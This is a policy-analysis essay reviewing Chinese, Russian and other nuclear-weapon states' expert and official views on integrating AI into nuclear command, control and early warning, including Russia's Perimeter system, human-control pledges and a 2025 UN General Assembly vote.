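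Chinese diplomats also use the term "human control" loosely. The People's Republic of China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) accepts weapons with "a high degree of autonomy" as long as they are always under human control. Because the diplomats see no conflict between the two, other governments can learn little from the term about how much a Chinese machine may do by itself. Su and Yuan make a similar complaint about the word "responsible", which China has not defined either. They think China is unlikely to propose any rule that would restrict the development of military AI.

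### How AI might join nuclear forces

Wu Xiaolong, Shi Shaozhu and Xia Liangbin gave the review's clearest list of ways to combine AI with nuclear weapons. In a 2020 article in a missile journal, they identified three: better intelligence analysis and decision support, better command and control, and more autonomous launchers.

For intelligence and decision support, software would compare data from many sources to recognise a nuclear attack faster and more accurately. It would also predict where an enemy might deploy nuclear weapons. In 2022, Han Hongtao, another author in the review, extended this to forecasting an opponent's production, deployment and use of the weapons. A false radar alarm becomes obvious when no missile lands, but a wrong forecast that an enemy is preparing to strike can look right for weeks.

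Han's ideas for the command system are mostly about protecting it. AI could defend it against cyberattacks and jamming, and networks could repair themselves after damage. These seem to be among the safer uses, because the software would maintain communications without interpreting their content.

More autonomous launchers would strengthen what Wu and his co-authors called the "autonomous strike capability" of nuclear weapons. They considered this technically achievable but were not describing a Chinese programme. The obstacles they listed were reliability, legal and moral opinion, and whether the military would trust the system. It is unclear how much autonomy they had in mind. Their wording could cover both a launcher that drives itself to a hiding place and one that decides when to fire. The second would break with the principle of human control.

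Other authors doubted that the technology was ready. Zhao Wei, Ye Jun and Wang Bin, who wrote about military command generally in 2022, said that the models had little training data and few examples with a known right answer, and that nobody had tested the algorithms against data from real combat. They suggested collecting training data from online war games. This might help with air battles, but no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war, and players who risk nothing are a poor guide to how frightened leaders behave. The three also judged AI far below human level at making sense of a battlefield. That judgment is now dated, but nuclear data is still as scarce as it was in 2022.

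China's plans could make AI more attractive for early warning. According to *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 analysis in the American Jamestown Foundation's China Brief, the Pentagon believes that China is building sensors that would let it launch on warning. If China adopted that posture, it would need time-saving software far more than France does, and a false alarm could make it the first to use nuclear weapons, despite its pledge not to be. Chinese experts expect AI to screen incoming data, separate false warnings from real ones and suggest responses to commanders.

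### The dangers Chinese experts name

Bad data is a recurring worry. An enemy could "contaminate" a warning system's training data so that the system misclassifies what it detects, or could disguise its own mobile launchers. According to one passage in the review, people often cannot verify such a system's warnings in the real world. China Brief also reports a fear that someone might plant deepfakes of senior leaders where a foreign intelligence service would find them, leaving its analysts to work from fabricated evidence of an order or a threat.

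Wu and his co-authors thought that people would probably not believe a system's instruction if the system could not explain it. In France, Benjamin Hautecouverture feared the opposite, that commanders would trust an algorithm because it had so often been right. Both could happen with the same system, since officers might ignore it at first and stop questioning it after years of use.

Several authors expect AI to leave people less time to think. Chen Xi and two colleagues argued in 2021 that intelligent early warning makes it hard for people to stop a false alarm. Analysts at China's National University of Defense Technology were concerned, according to China Brief's summary, that AI could help cyberattackers paralyse nuclear systems so fast that the victim would struggle to identify the attacker. This would add to the pressure to use nuclear weapons, especially for a country that launches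 on warning.

The threat to retaliation matters particularly to China because its arsenal, though growing fast, is still relatively small. If AI revealed China's mobile missiles and submarines, the United States could destroy many of them, perhaps with conventional weapons, and use missile defences against whatever China launched in return. Zhang Dongdong, writing in 2022, called the result "unilateral guaranteed destruction". Probably the most important point in this part of the debate comes from Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University, who wrote that AI does not have to make retaliation impossible, because weakening its credibility is enough.

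An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a country has twenty mobile launchers with one missile each, and an attacker has the same independent chance of finding and destroying each launcher. If that chance is 50 per cent, the attacker has about a one in a million chance of destroying all twenty. If it is 90 per cent, the chance of destroying them all rises to 12 per cent. If missile defences then stop half of the surviving missiles, each launcher has only a 5 per cent chance of landing a warhead, and the chance that none lands is 36 per cent. An attacker would have to be reckless to accept those odds, since at least one warhead would probably get through. But the defender, which was almost certain it could retaliate, must now hope that its rival is not reckless, and it may respond by building more missiles or planning to fire them sooner.

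Other Chinese scholars doubt that p will rise so far. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong argued in 2020 that AI could not fundamentally change the ability of the major powers' weapons to survive an attack or get past defences. According to China Brief, sceptics argue that drones with conventional explosives are ineffective against reinforced silos and have a shorter range than ballistic missiles. They also argue that mountains and oceans are large, and that no navy could deploy enough underwater drones to search the oceans.

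Chinese experts worry about losing their own country's hidden missiles, but submarine tracking could also work in China's favour. The United States relies heavily on its fourteen ballistic missile submarines, while China has six. Chinese analysts suggest posting cheap underwater drones at the narrow passages that submarines use to reach their patrol areas. Yuan quotes an American study which found that Beijing has already placed advanced sensors in the sea and in space, and hopes eventually to track American submarines around the world.

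Su and Yuan divide the debate over strategic stability into pessimists and doubters. They quote Zhang Dongdong and the two Tsinghua scholars on how AI could undermine deterrence. Saalman, who read some of the same works, finds that these scholars also argue that better reconnaissance can give leaders more credible information, that more reliable early warning can prevent misjudgements, and that AI could help to verify disarmament. Opposing arguments therefore appear within individual articles as well as between authors, and Su and Yuan's choice of quotations makes the debate look more polarised than it is.

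### The consensus on a supporting role

Su and Yuan find that Chinese officials and experts both expect AI to be the key to winning future wars, and both insist on human intervention. Officials speak in general terms about weapons, while experts also address nuclear command directly. According to the review, there "seems a general consensus" among policy experts, academics and some PLA officers that AI should stay "auxiliary" in command at the strategic level, and that people should keep the authority to make the final decision, however quickly AI improves. By March 2024, Fei Su was reporting a consensus without the qualifier "seems", according to VCDNP's summary of the Vienna panel.

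The review's only citation for this finding is an April 2019 article by three writers in *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper. The footnotes are clearly misplaced here, because the previous one attributes a sentence from the 2021 position paper to the same 2019 article. The review has better support elsewhere. Long Kun and Xu Nengwu wrote in 2022 that nuclear powers should agree to ban AI from nuclear command and control and keep humans in charge of every launch platform. Nobody in the review argues that a machine should decide on a nuclear launch, so the consensus is probably real, at least among people who publish.

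"Auxiliary decision-making" is also a looser term than it sounds, because it is the usual Chinese term for decision support, which can include a great deal. In a 2022 study of American command systems, Wang Yuanhang used it for Deep Green, a US military project in which software would generate several plans and the commander would pick one without having to care about the details. A nuclear version would still count as auxiliary, even though software would have written the list of options.

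The consensus among Chinese experts is a limited guide to state policy. One scholar in the review complains of "considerable ambiguity" in China's position on autonomous weapons, which suggests that even the experts may not know what their government wants.

Su and Yuan sometimes present scholars' suggestions as government positions. They list avoiding AI in nuclear command among the steps that "China" has suggested to other powers, but their evidence is Long and Xu's article. They also credit China with reaching mutual agreements not to attack strategic assets with AI-enabled weapons, although the scholars they quote wrote only that China "can try" to reach such agreements. Yuan repeats the claim in 2026 and cites the 2021 position paper, but the ministry proposed no such agreements there.

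The Communist Party's hold over the army is a better reason to expect human control in China. Su and Yuan think the party's tradition of "commanding the gun" may reduce some of the risks. Saalman cites research suggesting that, in a nuclear campaign, orders would probably go straight from the Central Military Commission, the top military body, to the launch units. Leaders who bypass intermediate commanders are unlikely to hand the decision to software. But party control, like Britain's pledge of political control, does not address false warnings, and a very short chain of command leaves fewer people to question them.

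### How the 2023 picture has held up

Su and Yuan correctly wrote in 2023 that China had not officially tied human control to nuclear weapons. This changed in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden jointly affirmed human control over the decision to use them. In a white paper on arms control a year later, the Chinese government went back to the phrase "relevant weapons systems". Saalman takes the change of wording as a sign that China's posture is ambiguous and may shift.

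That may be reading too much into the wording. The ministry had already gone back to the older phrase in its April 2025 submission to the UN, and officials everywhere reuse approved language. The general wording also does not cancel the nuclear statement. Still, the government passed up two good opportunities to put the nuclear commitment into a document of its own.

Saalman's main addition is a list of AI functions in the guidance of the DF-26 missile and hypersonic glide vehicles, in radars and early-warning platforms, and in various drones. She writes in her summary that China "has integrated" these functions, but in her introduction she refers more cautiously to systems "thought to incorporate AI". The early-warning entry is the most relevant to NC3. If it is correct, AI is already in the part of the system that leaders use to learn whether they are under attack, but the Chinese government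 has not confirmed it.

Yuan's 2026 paper mostly agrees with the 2023 review, unsurprisingly, since he co-wrote it and reuses several passages almost unchanged. He finds that Chinese analysts still have little trust in AI and put human intervention at the centre, and that there is little public information about AI in China's nuclear command. He calls China's positions "ambivalent" and notes that China has declined to join international declarations on military AI. The newer Chinese articles he cites give these conclusions some additional support. The paper also shows signs of haste, including a footnote that reads only "Chinese sources here".

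One of the passages Yuan reuses from Su and Yuan could easily be misread as a disclosure about Chinese command systems. Su and Yuan quoted a Chinese article which said that the command systems "of nuclear powers" increasingly rely on deep learning. Yuan omits "of nuclear powers" and puts the sentence in his section on China, straight after a paragraph about China's nuclear modernisation.

Independent sources give some support to the picture of a cautious profession. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2026 RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, finds that many PLA decision-makers now expect major obstacles to adopting AI and new weaknesses that adversaries could exploit. China Brief also found an active debate about AI's uses and risks, and warned that expert writing has "limited predictive power" while the government stays silent about its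 plans.

In 2022 Han wrote that the main nuclear powers were not yet explicitly promoting AI in their nuclear systems, and Su and Yuan reported a consensus that they showed no clear intention of doing so. Of the experts' views, this is now the most outdated. Yuan repeats it in 2026, yet he also cites Ding and Jiang (2025), who write in *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* that Washington has let military AI spread from conventional to nuclear weapons. China Brief reports that Chinese analysts expect Beijing to respond by making its nuclear missiles more mobile and better able to get through defences.

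## Russia: military engineers and arms-control scholars

Russian military engineers write in detail about their own country's nuclear forces, including the air conditioning, while most Chinese authors discuss nuclear forces in general. The engineers have proposed software to supply mobile missile units, guard launch sites, predict equipment failures and sort radar signals. Russian arms-control scholars, who publish elsewhere, worry more about what American AI could do to Russia's missiles. The Russian government has published very little.

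### Two groups of authors

Shakirov's review covers two groups of authors who seldom meet. Officers and engineers, writing in military journals, ask how much radar data a crew can handle or how fast a supply order reaches a regiment. Scholars writing in international relations journals ask how AI would affect deterrence and arms control.

The separation matters because a technical improvement can look threatening from abroad. Suppose engineers halve the time it takes mobile missiles to leave their bases. The engineers would count this as a success because the missiles become harder to destroy, but American analysts might see them dispersing and conclude that Russia was about to attack. An arms-control scholar would quickly spot this problem, but probably doesn't read articles on missile logistics.

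Dmitry Stefanovich, a research fellow at a Moscow institute of international relations, is an exception. In an article for the Russian International Affairs Council, a think tank, he cites missile engineers' papers on maintenance and considers whether machines might one day launch a retaliatory strike.

Both groups use "AI" for some old software. Soviet researchers were studying neural networks for missile defence in the early 1960s. Stefanovich quotes an entry on military AI from the encyclopaedia of the Strategic Missile Forces, the service that operates Russia's land-based nuclear missiles. The entry covers decision support, missile guidance and "expert systems", which store specialists' knowledge, draw conclusions from it and explain how they reached them. So when a Russian author writes that the missile forces already use AI, the software may be rule-based.

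Official policy is hard to establish. According to VCDNP, Shakirov told the March 2024 panel in Vienna that no formal document set out how Russia's military should or would use AI. Yet his review mentions a concept for AI in weapons systems that Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, approved in 2022. The ministry has kept the concept secret, so Shakirov presumably meant that no public document existed.

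### Supplying and guarding the missiles

Much of the engineers' work is about routine support. In 2015 Isayev, Filatov, Fyodorov and Grevtsov proposed an automated logistics system for units with mobile intercontinental missiles. According to estimates in Shakirov's review, it would cut the time for processing information by almost two-thirds and the time for making decisions by about a quarter, and would double the chance of getting an order through under nuclear attack or jamming. The smaller saving in decision time is plausible, since officers would still have to make the decisions themselves.

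In 2018, three other engineers, Gaivoronsky, Kartunin and Voytsekhovsky, presented a neural network that estimates the remaining working life of missile equipment. They tested it on air conditioners. Stefanovich thinks such tools could be very useful because Russia has repeatedly extended the service life of old missiles. He may be right, but the test is weak evidence because missiles sit idle for nearly all their lives, so a model would have far fewer failures to learn from than with air conditioners, which run and break down often.

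In 2021 Matvienko and Uvarov listed eight classes of task for AI in the missile forces, including routing messages, protecting information, checking identities, monitoring the reliability of weapons and guarding launchers on patrol. Only one class, decision support for daily and combat management, comes close to the decision to launch. Saltini lists both guarding and decision support as "current" Russian uses of AI, in wording that closely matches Matvienko and Uvarov's. Their list does not show that the missile forces actually use AI for these tasks, although Stefanovich also writes that elements of AI already support decisions about managing the nuclear forces.

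Automation seems to have gone furthest in guarding the missile forces. Their commander, Colonel General Sergey Karakayev, has described vehicles that search for saboteurs with radar and optical sensors. According to Shakirov's review, some launch sites have a remote-controlled gun system called Dym-2 that can work under human control or autonomously. Engineers hope that neural networks will help such systems tell friend from foe. A mistake could kill a Russian soldier but would not start a nuclear war by itself. In a crisis, though, if a robot fired at a false target beside a missile silo, the Russian military might believe that an attack had begun. Shakirov asks states to study how auxiliary systems could affect critical ones in this way.

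The missile forces are also buying drones. In *Russia's Strategic Missile Forces to be equipped with modern UAVs* (2025), a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, Karakayev said that their drone fleet had more than doubled in a year. He planned to add drones for reconnaissance and strikes.

### Radar and early warning

Lieutenant Colonel Andrey Zhuravlev, another author in the review, argues that there is now too much radar imagery for people to process effectively and that neural networks should do it. Stefanovich wants AI in early warning to do more, including assessing an attack's scale, its source and the attacker's possible intentions, predicting the damage and helping to prepare a response. These tasks are much harder than sorting radar signals, partly because there are no real nuclear missile attacks to learn from.

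Saltini reports that Russian specialists consider AI particularly valuable in areas such as radar processing, "where the risks of system malfunctions are comparatively small". That description of the risks is hard to accept for early-warning radar, where a malfunction could cause the kind of false alarm people fear. It makes more sense if people check the radar's output, as the Russians who build and run these systems insist they must.

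Yury Anoshko, who heads a company in the radar industry, accepts AI for calculations and diagnosing faults in radar stations. In Shakirov's review, Anoshko insists that people must make any decision based on warning data, because a software error could have irreversible consequences, and he cites the film *Terminator* as a warning. Sergey Suchkov, head of the main missile-warning centre, described a case from March 2022 in which his staff made the final judgment on an apparent North Korean launch.

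A single launch in peacetime is about the easiest case such a crew could face. The Don-2N radar near Moscow can automatically track more than a hundred ballistic targets, but an operator still has to press a button to launch the interceptors. Nobody can examine a hundred tracks in a few minutes, so the operator would mostly be deciding whether to trust the radar.

### Command and the launch order

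Vasily Burenok is one of Russia's most prominent writers on military AI. The NATO Defense College notes that he previously headed the 46th Central Research Institute, which studies future weapons and became the defence ministry's lead organisation for AI research in 2021. He expects AI to determine how efficiently armies fight, but he has also written about its problems. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), a study by the American defence research organisation CNA, cites him among Russian military thinkers who distinguish the hype from what current systems can do. They worry that adversaries could attack through AI systems and that design errors could damage Russia's own equipment.

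According to Saltini, some Russian analysts want AI throughout the command structure instead of in isolated tasks. She names none of them, and her footnote cites the French review, presumably by mistake. Russia does have this ambition, and has spent two decades on an automated system meant to connect sensors, commanders and weapons at every level, according to *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, from the American think tank CSIS. The war in Ukraine has made that project a lower priority, and the armed forces now put more effort into small programs that do one job, such as turning drone footage into targets for artillery.

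In nuclear command, Stefanovich expects machine learning to help move forces out of the way of an attack and improve retaliation planning. Saltini's table lists threat detection, damage prediction and retaliation planning as interests of "the expert community" in Russia. All three appear in similar words in Stefanovich's article, so some of this apparent community view may come from one civilian scholar.

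Her table also says that Russian experts see AI as potentially useful for "semi-automatic launch order transmission". The source is the CNA study, not Shakirov's review, and the entry may describe an old practice. SIPRI (2024) lists automated communication of launch orders among the uses of rule-based AI that date back to the Cold War. Karakayev says that the Russian system for delivering combat orders is "automated", meaning that it needs a person to act, rather than "automatic", meaning that it acts by itself. Delivering a person's order faster is a much smaller change than letting software give the order.

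Russian military authors are close to unanimous that humans should stay involved in the decision itself. CNA found that they "adamantly maintain" in their writings that humans should stay in the loop, especially in nuclear operations. Lieutenant General Igor Fazletdinov, who was first deputy commander of the missile forces in 2023, wrote that no level of AI should exclude people from controlling nuclear systems. Karakayev rejects the idea that AI will replace the officers on duty.

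None of this makes Russian officers reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Human control prevents a launch that nobody chose, but not a deliberate one. Russian Life's *War, Made Nuclear* (2023) reports that in the same period Fazletdinov wrote in the ministry's main theoretical journal about a new military strategy that would foresee using nuclear weapons.

Stefanovich criticizes the consensus more sharply. He writes that officers could remain at every step and still form their view of the situation "solely on the basis of a machine's conclusions". He finds this more threatening than the risks people usually fear from automation. An attacker who corrupted the incoming data could then mislead the whole chain of command without touching the launch system.

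### Perimeter

Foreign doubts about human control in Russia stem in large part from Perimeter, a Soviet system better known abroad as Dead Hand. Saltini writes that Soviet planners first considered letting a machine decide whether to retaliate if a nuclear attack hit Moscow or communications broke down, but built a semi-automatic system instead. Its sensors monitored light, radioactivity, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of an attack. If they detected one, the system could pass launch authority to commanders on the ground.

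So Perimeter automated the transfer of authority, but people still had to exercise that authority. They would have found it hard to refuse, because an officer who had lost contact with Moscow and whose instruments showed nuclear explosions would have had little means of checking and a strong reason to believe the worst.

Stefanovich thinks Perimeter could in theory issue and carry out launch orders by itself, but says a human always remains in the chain. He prefers to see Perimeter and its "signal rockets" as one more channel of nuclear command. The rockets broadcast launch orders in flight, so an order can get through even after an attack has destroyed the ordinary links. CNA is less sure about the human role, because Perimeter reportedly allows for some automated operations. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, treats Perimeter as a precedent for semi-autonomous launch.

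Much about the system is secret, so outsiders do not know its current condition, who switches it on, or how much freedom the officers have once authority reaches them. There is also no public evidence that Russia has added machine learning to it. The four kinds of sensor that Saltini lists would work with simple thresholds, so the design did not need anything like modern AI.

A serious argument for a system of this kind is that leaders who are sure retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, and can wait to see whether the missiles are real. Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, went further in 2019 and argued that the United States should build its own AI-based version because the time to respond was shrinking. Luke O'Brien replied, as CNA recounts, that a war could destroy the sensors early and leave the software short of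 data. Requiring several signals before the system acts protects well against a single fault, but less well in a major conventional war, when bombing could shake the ground and cut communications in the same hour.

Stefanovich writes that fully automating a retaliatory strike is technically feasible, and that handing authority to machines in advance "may well return to the agenda" if strategic stability deteriorates rapidly. On this view, human control in Russia is a political choice that a later crisis could reverse. By June 2024, Russian and American diplomats were describing relations as the worst since the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Moscow nuclear ready for AI era* (2024).

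### What the arms-control scholars fear

Russian scholars disagree with some of their Western colleagues about how to define strategic stability. *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability* (2023), which compares American and Russian discourse, defines it broadly as the absence of incentives for armed conflict between nuclear powers. According to Stefanovich, the Russian foreign ministry bases stability on the ability to strike the enemy and assure retaliation. By that standard, AI that helps Russian warheads survive and get past missile defences increases stability. Stefanovich mostly agrees, but adds that a rival will treat any new capability as a potential threat.

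The same standard makes American AI look dangerous even when it has no connection with nuclear weapons. CNA lists Russian worries that satellites could track mobile missiles more closely, missile defences could improve, and swarms of unmanned vehicles could destroy command posts. Authors cited in Shakirov's review describe swarms of cruise missiles that fly extremely low and regroup on the way to Russia's nuclear forces. Vadim Kozyulin argued in 2018 that AI blurs the distinction between the roles of nuclear and conventional weapons, because nuclear weapons might take on tactical missions while conventional ones take on strategic missions. If a conventional swarm destroyed a missile regiment, Russian leaders would have to decide whether to respond with nuclear weapons.

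Shakirov published his review in November 2023. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used small drones, smuggled into Russia on lorries, to damage or destroy long-range bombers at several air bases, including some of types that can carry nuclear weapons. The raid showed that cheap drones can threaten nuclear forces, whatever part AI played in it.

Some Russian scholars are also uneasy about their own country's weapons. Poseidon, which Vladimir Putin presented in 2018, is an unmanned underwater vehicle that can carry a nuclear warhead. According to Shakirov's review, Tselitskiy saw it as the start of an underwater arms race, and Dvorkin doubted that it added much to Russia's existing deterrent. Stefanovich warned of the risks if such vehicles got out of control or ran into an adversary's drones. Human control of the launch order would not fully address these concerns, because they are about the autonomous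 vehicle that carries the warhead.

Researchers at the defence ministry, led by Protasov, described two possible futures. AI might make deterrence universal and stability absolute, or it might give one side the illusion of assured superiority and so raise the risk of unintended escalation. The second seems easier to imagine, because a government can test its software in its own exercises for years without learning how the other side's software will behave.

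Russia raised some of these concerns in diplomacy. In December 2021 General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the General Staff, said that a new "security equation" with the United States should cover AI along with weapons, space and cyberspace. The war in Ukraine halted the talks in which Russia had raised the idea.

### Why Russia counts as the least open

Saltini judges Russia "even less transparent than China" on human control, because the nature and extent of that control are still debated. Her table of possible uses supports this judgement, as Russia is the only one of the five states for which it lists no official source.

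The table slightly undervalues Shakirov's material, which includes remarks by Karakayev, the commander of the missile forces, and by the head of the warning centre. Karakayev's distinction between automated and automatic systems is more specific about nuclear command than anything the study quotes from a Chinese or French official, although an officer's remark does not commit the state.

Participants in a 2025 roundtable, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025), noted that four of the five states had agreed to political statements that humans should control nuclear decisions. The United States, Britain and France did so in 2022 and China in 2024. Russia had not, so its officers' consensus had not become a government promise. Some doubt about human control may be useful to Moscow, since an enemy who suspects that Perimeter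 could retaliate by itself has less to gain from killing Russia's leaders first.

### Statements and evidence since 2024

Russian officials now talk about military AI often, but rarely about AI in nuclear command. In June 2024 the deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said that recent work on deterrence would keep Russia secure for decades, even in an era of AI competition. He was answering a question about nuclear security and, in the remarks The Sun (Malaysia) reported, did not explain how AI related to that work. The American think tank CNAS (2024) thought Russia would likely use AI in the command, management and use of its nuclear forces. This forecast is reasonable, and Stefanovich's article suggests the same, but the forecast does not show what Russia has installed.

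Denis Manturov, the first deputy prime minister, said in TASS's *AI already being integrated into Russian equipment* (2025) that neural networks were already helping military equipment process data and destroy targets quickly. That December, the defence minister, Andrey Belousov, called for particular attention to AI because it would improve decisions by commanders "at all levels", according to TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention* (2025). He was speaking about the armed forces as a whole, so although the phrase literally includes the commanders of nuclear forces, it would be a stretch to treat it as a nuclear policy.

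TASS's *Burevestnik cruise missile processes large stock of data with AI* reports one claim about a nuclear weapon. In January 2026 Valery Polovinkin of the Krylov research centre said that the control systems of the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, use AI to process maps of the terrain and the stars. Missiles have navigated by terrain and stars for decades without deep learning, so calling this "AI" may again be an overstatement. This kind of guidance also operates only after someone has ordered the launch.

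CSIS gives the most detailed recent account of Russian command software, though it covers conventional war. It finds that Russian doctrine gives AI a supporting role: software interprets sensor data and recommends actions, while commanders keep formal authority. The military rates its AI for images and sound at 6 to 9 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness, and its AI for text at only 1 to 3. If nuclear forces follow the same pattern, they would use AI for radar and perimeter security well before they used it to draft briefings for the president.

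The low rating for text may not last, because Russian developers already adapt foreign models that anyone can download, such as the Chinese Qwen and the French Mistral, and run them on closed military networks. They also have a growing store of drone footage from Ukraine, labelled with the results of each strike, to train battlefield software, but they have no comparable data for early warning of a nuclear attack.

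## Where the five states agree and where they part

Saltini found that the five nuclear-weapon states agree on four things. None accepts the complete automation of nuclear decisions. All see uses for AI in early warning, surveillance, decision support and communications. They recognise that bad data could cause errors by an AI system and the people who rely on it, and each fears that a rival will adopt advanced AI first. She found that they differ over what human control means, and over doctrine, openness, ties to industry and ethics.

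The five states' agreement against full automation is fairly well supported. Their agreement on useful applications has much less official backing than the study's table of their interests suggests. They also share a fear of rivals, which may divide them more than it unites them.

### What the five have in common

In 2023 Saltini had to infer the agreement against full automation from scattered public records, because official documents on human control often leave out nuclear weapons. The evidence improved in November 2024, when China's government applied the principle of human control to nuclear weapons in a joint statement by Xi Jinping and Joe Biden. For Russia, the evidence still consists of remarks by officers and scholars.

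According to VCDNP, Saltini, Fei Su, Héloïse Fayet and Oleg Shakirov agreed at a panel in Vienna in March 2024 that the five states regard full automation in NC3 as "inconceivable", and that it should remain so. All four had written parts of the study, so their agreement is not independent support for the study's finding. They also said that the states interpret "human-in-the-loop" differently. Su pointed out that there are no benchmarks for how much AI in NC3 is acceptable, or for which developments a rival might see as escalation.

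A government that never meant to automate nuclear launches gives up little by promising to keep them under human control. The promise would matter more in a severe crisis, when leaders who feared dying in a first strike might want a machine to retaliate for them. Of the five states, only Russia has not made the promise, and its Perimeter system is the closest any of them has to such a machine.

Saltini writes that the five states "would agree" that insufficient, corrupted or biased data and cyberattacks can mislead decision-makers. The conditional is appropriate because she relies on officials in some countries and only on experts in others. Still, the point is hard to dispute, and each government has a selfish reason to act on it because its own equipment is at risk. But she also warns that states and other groups may try to compromise an adversary's AI, and a government that worries about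 corrupted data in its own warning systems may see a use for it in a rival's.

The fear of rivals combines two different worries. The United States wants to keep its military superiority, and Russia links progress in AI to its global standing, so both have reason to fear falling behind. France, according to Saltini, mainly fears that other nuclear powers will rely on AI too much. Britain seems to have both worries. A government that fears falling behind will want to adopt AI sooner, while one that fears overreliance by others will want its rivals to wait. These governments would bring different aims to a negotiation, although the study counts them as agreeing.

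Some experts expect this competition to affect nuclear command less than other military fields, because today's algorithms are too unpredictable and opaque for it. Saltini reports their view but thinks the appeal of an early advantage could overcome this caution.

### How much official interest the table shows

The finding that all five states see value in AI relies heavily on a table in which Saltini compares their views on five functions of NC3. All twenty-five cells contain an entry. She cites at least one official source in sixteen of them and only experts in the other nine. The United States and France have official sources in all five of their cells, Britain and China in three each, and Russia in none.

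The French score is surprising because Fayet found no official French document on AI in NC3. Saltini's notes help explain it. The table below uses those notes and the country reviews to sort her official entries by type of source.

| Function | United States | Britain | France | China | Russia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early warning | Nuclear forces, no mention of AI | Experts only | Remark about other states' use of AI | Nuclear forces, no mention of AI | Experts only |
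| Intelligence and surveillance | General military AI | General military AI | General military AI | Experts only | Experts only |
| Decision support and command | Nuclear forces, no mention of AI | General military AI | General military AI | General military AI | Experts only |
| Targeting and delivery | General military AI | General military AI | General military AI | General military AI | Experts only |
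| Secure communications | Nuclear forces and AI | Experts only | General military AI | Experts only | Experts only |

Eleven of the sixteen official entries concern AI in the armed forces as a whole. Four of the five French entries cite the same 2019 report by a defence ministry task force on AI, and all three British entries cite the 2022 Defence AI Strategy. The American entry on targeting comes from Lieutenant General Michael Kurilla's testimony at a Senate nomination hearing in February 2022. The Pentagon's news service reported the testimony under a headline about AI and autonomy in warfare.

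Three more entries record a wish for better nuclear warning or decision support without mentioning AI. The French entry on early warning seems to be based on Emmanuel Chiva's remark about what France's competitors do. The remaining entry, on American secure communications, cites the same page of the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review as the two American entries that do not mention AI, so the words "by using AI" may be Saltini's addition. As far as the notes show, at most one of the sixteen entries records a government's interest in AI for its own nuclear command.

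The general documents still provide some evidence about nuclear policy. A ministry that wants AI to merge data for all its commanders might well want the same for its nuclear commanders. But governments are most likely to make an exception for nuclear forces. In France, the president controls nuclear strategy, so the military's enthusiasm for AI is very little evidence of what that strategy will be.

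The notes also contain some mistakes. The entry on China's interest in AI for command cites the 2015 defence white paper, but the wording fits the 2017 AI plan much better. The notes for two entries on "the expert community", one British and one Chinese, refer to government documents. The British expert entry on communications cites a report from a German institute.

Expert sources appear in twenty-three of the twenty-five cells, so the table is much better evidence of what specialists think. Even there, experts who seem to agree under one label can have very different uses in mind. On surveillance, Chinese experts want to predict where an enemy will deploy nuclear weapons, while the Russian entry is about guarding patrol routes and installations. On targeting, American experts hope for missiles that get through defences more accurately, while the British entry includes missile interception.

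Some official statements since 2023 have supported the finding. In December 2024 the US Congress welcomed AI for early-warning networks and strategic communications. The American column mostly lacked such explicit statements. More support came from governments' explanations for refusing to back a UN resolution.

### What the governments have promised

Governments among the five have made two joint promises about human control, which cover different parts of the chain from warning to launch. The 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France covers all actions critical to informing and executing a nuclear decision, but does not mention AI. In November 2024, in the context of military AI, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

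The 2022 promise is broader, though a government could still narrow it considerably by deciding which actions are critical. If merging satellite and radar data counts as a routine technical step, software can do it without human involvement. The 2024 statement is clearer about AI but covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China has therefore promised less than the three Western states, and the United States has promised less jointly with China than with its allies.

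American officials have used the phrase "human in the loop" in two senses. Saltini cites the Biden administration's rule that people make the final decision. She also quotes Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, who in June 2023 spoke of a human in the loop for the "command, control, and employment of nuclear weapons". Sullivan's sense is broader, because command and control include much that happens before a president decides anything.

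Britain's pledge of "political control" and China's older principle that people should be able to suspend a weapon system at any time add two more meanings to "human in the loop." An official who says his country keeps a human in the loop could mean that a person checks the data, makes the choice, can stop the machine, or answers to voters for what it does, and a government can meet one of these conditions without meeting another.

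### The UN vote

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly tried to broaden the promise of human control to cover nuclear command, control and communications systems as well as the decision to launch. In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), member states demanded human control and oversight of these systems, including those that use AI. They also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control, and to affirm that the systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

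The word "operationalizing" makes the request demanding, because a government would have to explain how its people exercise control. The resolution is not legally binding, and its sponsors softened the request by making reports to other states voluntary and adding an exception for national security.

The General Assembly resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, Israel and North Korea. China abstained, as did India and Pakistan.

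The reasons given by the four opposing states do not show that they rejected human control. RSIS reports that the United States, Britain and France objected because the text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for NC3. China gave a similar reason for abstaining. Russia thought it premature for the General Assembly to take up the matter before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. Britain and France voted against a text that quotes their own policy on human control, and they are unlikely to have objected to that part.

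These explanations are probably better evidence for Saltini's finding about useful applications than anything official in her table. If RSIS summarised them correctly, the British and French governments have now said that AI could benefit nuclear command, which neither had said in the documents she used. China's government has come close to saying so. In these explanations, the governments do not specify which benefits they have in mind or whether they plan to pursue them.

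The complaint about benefits has some basis in the resolution. The UN General Assembly recognised that AI could help to verify nuclear disarmament, but it did not mention better early warning or more reliable communications. The Assembly also opened the resolution by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. That language may have put off governments that intend to keep their weapons, although RSIS does not include it among the reasons it reports.

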